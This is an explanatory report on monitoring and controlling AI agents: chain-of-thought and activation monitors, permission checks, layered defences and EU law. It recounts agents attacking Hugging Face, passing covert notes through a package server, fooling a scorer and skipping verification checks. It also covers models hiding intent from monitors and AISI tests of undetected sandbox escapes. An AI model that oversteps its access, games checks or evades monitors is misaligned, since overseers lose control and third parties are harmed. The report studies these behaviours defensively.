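Testing can't easily confirm rates this low. If a model behaves well in all of n independent runs, the usual 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 runs without a failure. The runs would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model didn't recognise a test and behave better as a result.

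## Can monitoring the model's reasoning catch what permission checks miss?

Even a well-trained model will sometimes overstep, so developers also monitor agents while they work. A permission check covers only the action an agent is about to take. A monitor can also look for the reason behind it, either in the chain of thought or in the numbers the model computes internally, so it may catch a harmful plan even when every step so far has been permitted. OpenAI believes its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But two studies from late 2026, one by OpenAI, suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor.

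### Reading the chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model with instructions about what to look for. It reads the agent's written reasoning, normally together with its tool calls, and returns a label or a suspicion score, often with a short explanation. OpenAI's current monitors check both single steps and sequences of activity for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards.

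If the harness waits for the monitor's answer before carrying out a tool call, the monitor can stop the action. Waiting slows the agent down, so a developer may run the monitor alongside the agent or afterwards, but then the monitor can only raise an alert.

Written reasoning is informative because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. It can solve harder problems by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, so a complicated plan tends to appear in the text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring this text a "new and fragile opportunity", though they did not expect it to catch everything.

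OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an early test in which GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model. GPT-4o could detect o3-mini cheating on coding tasks, and this could work far better than checking actions and outputs alone. It is encouraging that a weaker model could do this, since a developer's most capable model has no stronger one to monitor it.

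The same research found that when OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts" during training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. A developer who rewards innocent-looking reasoning, even by mistake, can therefore ruin the monitor. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training, and concluded that the effect on monitoring was probably small. Redwood Research judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the company's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have raised. OpenAI now monitors reasoning throughout the training of its frontier models while also training them against misaligned behaviour, so it will have to keep the monitors' assessments of that reasoning out of the training scores.

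*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without access to the chain of thought. Access helped when an agent stated in its reasoning that it was pursuing a side task but nothing in its tool calls showed this. The main tests still gave monitors only the agent's actions, because a model's reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what led to the action.

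A misleading chain of thought also does the most damage in those cases. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. If the actions also look harmless, the monitor has no other evidence of a problem.

### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. To build one, researchers collect examples of two kinds, such as honest and deceptive answers, and record the model's activations for each. They then fit a set of weights that separates the two. In its simplest form, a probe computes

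s = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are the fitted weights, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If s is above a chosen threshold, the system can raise an alert or stop the model.

A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed h. The probe can produce a score before the model finishes writing a tool call. It also doesn't depend on the model writing its reasoning down, which makes probes attractive if models come to do more of their reasoning silently.

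A reviewer can read the passage that triggered an alert from a chain-of-thought monitor, but a probe on the model's activations gives only a score. The probe may also have learned to detect something other than deception, such as a difference in topic between the honest and deceptive training examples. Each model needs its own probe because activations differ between models. A company that uses a model over the internet normally has no access to its activations, so it depends on the developer to run the probe.

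OpenAI recognises in its monitorability research that activations could provide evidence, but it has relied heavily on the chain of thought. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. A developer that lost the chain of thought today therefore could not fully replace it with probes.

### A harmless note and a skipped check

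One of the earliest events in the OpenAI incident shows what monitoring an agent's reasoning can add to permission checks. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It saved a note on the package server asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. OpenAI had given the agents credentials for that server, and the agent exploited no flaw in using them, so a permission check would have allowed the note.

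In its reasoning, the agent wrote that it "could communicate by uploading note", although it was supposed to work alone. A monitor instructed to look for unauthorised communication could have flagged this sentence on the day the message board began. A read-only credential might also have prevented the note, but someone would have had to foresee that agents would use a package server to send messages.

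A rule about actions can also catch what a monitor of the agent's reasoning misses. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped verification. The reasoning behind such a step can be innocent, since the user wants the software deployed and the check is in the way. A monitor looking for deception or hostile intent would find neither, and a probe trained to detect deception would also miss it. A rule against skipping safety checks catches the command regardless of the reason for it. Anthropic's auto mode, which ignores the agent's reasoning by design, blocks actions of this kind because they could affect systems that other people use.

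A developer could tell the reasoning monitor to look for overreach as well, but the monitor would then have to judge what the user had authorised. Auto mode got that judgement wrong in most of the misses Anthropic examined.

Reasoning can also look worse than the action that follows. During the July attack, some agents read about the intrusion on the message board and decided to stay out of it. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." A monitor that flags any discussion of hacking would flag that agent along with those that took part. A monitor has to check both the reasoning and the next action to distinguish an agent that considers an attack from one that carries it out.

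### More than a day's warning

Before the incident, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations from which the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says that its current system "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

This is plausible because the agents discussed what they were doing openly and at length, even when they were trying to fool the automated scorer. They had also regained internet access by 8 July, three days before they first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers, so the monitor had plenty of material to examine.

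But this is a judgement in hindsight. For its reviews of past runs, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI does not say which activity would have triggered the page, or how many harmless runs the same settings would have flagged. The number of false alarms matters because a monitor that pages staff constantly could also have caught the attack, but staff would soon have started ignoring it.

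Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim. METR and Redwood Research did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims.

An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had responded better than they did on 27 June, when they let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

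The company has also extended its monitoring. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations that use tools with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra-class models with tools.

### Are models becoming harder to monitor?

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In March 2026 the outlook for monitorability was fairly good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that frontier models had little ability to control what their reasoning revealed.

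By the end of the year, the evidence was more worrying. In May, AISI had published a report on how oversight might deteriorate, summarised in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* The report was based partly on 25 expert interviews. As AISI tested new models, it then tracked the properties that make monitoring possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

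Newer models can generally do more reasoning without writing it down, and have more control over what they do write. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the AISI report, gives figures for the unwritten reasoning. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most.

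AISI also instructed models to try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and it refused in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of runs there (0.36 × 0.45) ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the figure doesn't describe the product that customers use. The result still suggests that checking actions alone won't make up for a loss of visible reasoning.

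OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes. It measures how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the chain of thought it writes. The first ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. Researchers measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

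Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. A lower perplexity is better, and lowering it is a main purpose of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

Wang and colleagues found that lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (5 December 2026), draganover collected further evidence linking lower perplexity to better unwritten reasoning and called on all frontier developers to publish their own figures.

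This is awkward for developers because the decline seems to be a side effect of better pretraining, which a company is unlikely to give up even if it is willing to stop penalising bad thoughts.

Neither study shows that monitors now fail in ordinary use. OpenAI describes its two measures as imperfect proxies, because a model that can reason silently may still write its plans down. AISI tested whether models could control their chain of thought when explicitly told to, and it has no figures for how often they do so unprompted. However, OpenAI's system card for Astra provides some direct evidence of a decline, reporting that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

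### When a warning comes too late

Suppose the first detectable sign of trouble comes h minutes before the harm. If the monitor takes d minutes to raise an alert and people take r minutes to stop the agent, the alert prevents the harm only if

d + r < h

OpenAI's targets allow up to 30 minutes for a notification and 30 more for a decision. That total of about an hour would be ample with a day's notice, but individual steps of the attack were much faster. According to OpenAI's published timeline, an agent uploaded a file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC on 11 July. Three minutes later it had obtained internal data from a production server, and by 05:04 working credentials were on the agents' message board. If the upload had been the first sign, an hour-long response would have come too late.

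A monitor that can only warn is therefore most useful against harm that builds up slowly or can be undone. It also lets people connect events that look minor in isolation. One note on a package server may not justify stopping anything, but similar notes from several training runs would point to a problem with the server or the training, and staff could then halt a whole group of runs. The record is also useful afterwards, as it was when investigators used the agents' reasoning to work out why the agents had joined the attack.

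To prevent a fast or irreversible action, such as sending out a confidential file, the monitor must finish its review before the harness executes the tool call. It can then stop an action that every permission rule allows, if the reasoning reveals what the action is for. But each false alarm interrupts legitimate work, and the wait delays harmless actions too. A developer could reduce these problems by making the agent wait only before irreversible actions and letting the monitor review the rest as the agent works. If the agent's reasoning reveals nothing, the action will go ahead unless a permission rule, a sandbox or a check on the action itself stops it.

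## Which controls are in use, and where do their advocates disagree?

Most agent products rely on approval prompts, written rules and limits on what the agent can access. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, but few had reached customers by the spring of 2026. Nearly everyone who builds or studies these systems accepts that several controls are useful, but they disagree about which one should take precedence.

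### What 21 products had in April 2026

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews 59 papers, 26 security plugins and 21 agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It counts how many products and papers offer each kind of control.

| Control | Products (of 21) | Papers (of 59) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the files, tools and networks an agent can reach | 16 | 4 |
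| Approval of actions while the agent works | 15 | 5 |
| Written policies | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels on data or tools | 0 | 8 |
| Automated checks against the user's intent | 0 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues see a mismatch between the controls companies sell and those academics study. Their numbers only partly support this, since written policies are the subject of the most papers and are also common in products. But separate software mechanically enforces most of the academic policies, while five of the products' policy mechanisms are just text that the model reads and might not follow.

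The limits that products place on agents also tend to loosen. Every click on "always allow" expands what the agent may do, and few products offer a way to narrow it again. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues trace this well-known accident to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

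The survey relies on public documentation, so it could have missed controls that companies don't describe. The zero for trust labels covers only labels that users can see. Salesforce, for example, labels data internally.

The survey also found no automated intent checks, but at least two of the most widely used coding agents now have one. As Wang and colleagues define it, an automated intent check compares the agent's actions with the user's ordinary request, without asking the user anything. Claude Code's auto mode does this when its classifier decides whether the user authorised a command. Anthropic had described auto mode in March, before the survey's cut-off. OpenAI's auto-review does something similar for Codex.

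This weakens the survey's argument (Wang and colleagues) that the agreement among 21 products is a natural experiment showing that human decisions are more reliable than automated ones. The products may agree because approval prompts are easy to build and companies copy one another. When Anthropic measured how well people answered its approval prompts, it moved most of the decisions to a model.

### Limits outside the model

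OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, argues for limits that hold whatever the model decides. It recommends asking what an agent could complete before anyone else has to make a decision. OpenAI calls the worst such outcome the "maximum completed effect". If an agent can draft an email to a customer but a person has to send it, the agent can't disclose information through that email on its own. It may still have read sensitive records and have another way to send them out, so the company has to check for other routes too.

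In one of the guide's examples, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and text in the code repository tells the agent to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence here. The repository's rules should block the unsafe changes, and the agent should have permission to propose a fix but not to merge it. With these controls, the agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but no harmful change reaches production.

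Engineers can test such a limit by checking that the forbidden action fails, but they can't test a model's judgement the same way, because the next case may be worded differently. OpenAI therefore separates enforced controls from advisory ones, such as a model that reviews actions, and says companies should never rely on advisory controls alone for "effects that must not occur automatically". To follow this advice, a company that uses auto-review would still need fixed limits, because auto-review can approve a request without a person.

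Limits enforced outside the agent depend on somebody having foreseen the problem. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and amount may both be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. OpenAI would confine the agent's authority to the task and require separate approval for new commitments. That works if the payment system can distinguish a renewal from an ordinary invoice, but a system that checks only the vendor and amount will approve the payment.

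### Can anyone but the user know what the user wants?

Wang and colleagues would keep a person in charge because only the user knows what the user wants. Requests are often too vague to judge an agent's actions by. "Fix this bug" leaves open what the agent may change to fix it, and "read the file and follow its instructions" authorises whatever an attacker has put in the file. A rule such as "only read files in this folder" comes directly from the user and needs no interpretation. They add that a model guarding another model can be fooled in the same ways.

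They expect better models to help, but not to remove the need for people. A more capable model still can't supply a fact that is missing from everything it can read. They cite work by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which letting agents ask questions improved success on vague programming tasks by up to 74%.

This is a good argument for asking the user questions, but a weaker one for approval prompts. A person who approves a command has to know what they want and understand what the command will do, and the user has the advantage only in knowing what they want. In Anthropic's test, professional testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Wang and colleagues agree that human participation is "broken" in its current form, and compare it with early browser warnings about unsafe websites. Most people ignored those warnings until researchers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less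 often and made the safe choice automatic.

AutoPermissions, a research system that Wang and colleagues discuss, predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Wang and colleagues would use such predictions to draft policies for the user to edit. But accuracy is a poor measure when most decisions are the same. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a program that always predicted "yes" would be 97% accurate there and would never block an action. A system trained on approvals also learns what users clicked, which may differ from what they wanted.

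The dispute is easier to settle if we separate facts a reviewer can look up from those only the user can supply. When an agent wants to cancel a computing job, the job's owner is usually on record, and a reviewer with read access can check it. But only the user may know whether "clean up the PR" includes permission to overwrite earlier work, and even the user may not have thought about it. Better models and more context should help with the first kind of case. In the second, somebody has to ask the user, preferably before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task. Wang and colleagues propose software that looks for such ambiguities in advance, but they haven't built or tested it.

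### The case for better judgement

However tight its limits, an agent still has to choose among the actions they permit, so its judgement matters. OpenAI's guide compares the agent in its invoice example with an employee doing the same job, who recognises the renewal as a new commitment and asks before going ahead. The employee doesn't need a rule about subscriptions to do this, and an agent with the same judgement would stop too, including in the many other situations that no rule covers.

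The defences in Google's 2025 paper on agent security include models because fixed rules take little account of context. OpenAI reportedly relies heavily on the model's own alignment. Its strongest evidence is that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the test OpenAI designed after the July incident.

Wang and colleagues object that using one model to guard another is circular, and that making both more capable won't reduce the problem. This now seems too pessimistic about prompt injection, because recent models resist most planted instructions in tests, and auto mode's classifier never receives the tool results where those instructions usually arrive. The objection is stronger for vague requests, where a capable agent and a capable reviewer may both assume the user consented to more than they did.

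A fixed limit outside the model also gives a company assurance that better judgement can't. A model that behaves well in every test may still fail once in 100,000 runs, and a large developer would see such failures regularly. That is a reason to keep the outside limits, but judgement still matters because most of what an agent does happens within them.

### Do layers fail independently?

Like Google, OpenAI recommends several layers of defence. Its guide puts controls in five places: the model, the boundary between agent and tool, the system or data affected, the network and runtime, and the monitoring that follows. Few people now argue against layers, but it is still unclear how much protection each additional one provides.

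Two checks that each miss one dangerous action in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes were unrelated. If both miss the same actions, together they still miss one in ten.

In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, human testers and auto mode judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so their mistakes can be compared. Auto mode missed 116. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so they should have refused about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. They refused only 6, so the commands auto mode missed were apparently harder for people too. Together, the two checks missed 10.4% of the commands, slightly more than the 9.5% expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. The difference was small because the testers caught so few commands in the first place, and it would matter more with more careful reviewers who tended to miss the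 same commands as auto mode.

A sandbox and a reviewer share fewer weaknesses than two reviewers do, because a sandbox doesn't have to interpret the user's consent and so can't misread it. But mechanical layers can also share a weakness. In the July incident, OpenAI's containers, virtual machines and network controls all left a path to the same package server.

Finding out what the layers all depend on is therefore more useful than counting them. OpenAI's guide advises companies to test tools in combination, because access to sensitive data is much more dangerous when the agent also has a tool that can send messages outside. Testing the controls together would help too. Engineers could assume that one shared service has failed and check which layers still work.

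### How much work is a guarantee worth?

Controls that offer a security guarantee usually reduce the useful work an agent completes. Planner designs that stop untrusted text from steering an agent have completed up to 30% fewer tasks on a common benchmark. RTBAS, a research system that asks for approval only when an action looks risky, stopped every targeted attack in its tests and completed 2% fewer tasks. Those tests measured known attacks, so the result isn't a guarantee. Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted RTBAS.

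Users can also respond to a strict control by turning it off. Let u be the share of work that people do with the control off, and r the share of harm that gets through when it is on. If the work is otherwise equally risky, the share of harm that remains is

u + (1 − u) × r

Suppose a strict control stops all harm, but people switch it off for a quarter of their work. Then 25% of the harm remains. A looser control that misses 10% of the harm but stays on for 95% of the work leaves 14.5% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10). These numbers are illustrative, but a quarter is plausible because 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. OpenAI similarly warns in its guide that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools.

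The stricter control stops more harm when users can't turn it off. A bank, for example, can lock its employees' settings, which brings u close to zero. The bank still has to decide whether the added protection is worth the lost work. For payments or confidential files it probably is, because nobody can reliably reverse a mistake. For edits to a draft that the user can restore in seconds, it wouldn't be worth losing nearly a third of completed tasks. Advocates of guarantees and advocates of judgement disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind.

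### What official guidance settles

Government guidance tends to favour limits outside the model. Joint guidance from Australia's signals agency and its partners places agents within existing security frameworks, and advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre focuses on limiting what a deceived model can do.

The agencies have been less specific about how to draw those limits. NIST has asked industry about least privilege for agents, and agent identity has no settled technical standard either. OpenAI's guide cites a proposal for authenticating and authorising agents, submitted to the body that sets internet standards, but notes that it is still an individual draft.

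Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tried to measure such gaps in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* by scoring 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to systems of several agents. The frameworks scored worst, averaging 1.231 on a three-point scale, on non-determinism, which means that the same agent may act differently each time. That result is plausible, since older frameworks assume predictable software. The exact scores deserve little weight, however, because generative AI drafted the list of threats and the reported totals are hard to reconcile. One framework reaches 65.3% coverage overall, yet the paper also reports that no framework covers most of any single category.

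### Does EU law reach a test that escapes?

The European Union has issued guidance, but its AI Act also legally requires companies that build the most capable models to evaluate the dangers and take steps to limit them. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these requirements since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

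Later that month, the European Commission sent more than 30 AI companies questions about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 9 October it convened its scientific advisers for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told them that the first requests asked about security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

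OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and requested more. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not found that either company broke the law, but if it does, it can fine that company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

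Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the exemption plainly covers testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. A Commission official replied that the Act doesn't apply during testing but becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both views and adds that the Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU.

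Apollo Research set out a broader reading of the Act, under which it could apply once a company deploys a system internally or once people in the EU use the system's output. This reading could cover agents that a company uses for its own work, but it doesn't obviously cover an evaluation, which looks much more like testing.

The exemption for activity before a model reaches the market may also cover only one of the two models in OpenAI's incident. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the exemption fits that model fairly well. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption seems harder to apply to that model, even if OpenAI was testing it at the time, because customers could already use it. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids some of this difficulty by expressly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of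 their models.

A narrow reading of the EU law would leave regulators dependent on what companies choose to disclose. The Next Web reported that Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that they had learned of the OpenAI breach "from a corporate blog". Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that companies can be fined for refusing the AI Office's information requests or giving misleading answers. But even on the Commission official's reading, the Act becomes enforceable only after an agent has escaped and affected the EU market. Until then, the company running a test would still choose its sandbox, monitor and approval rule.
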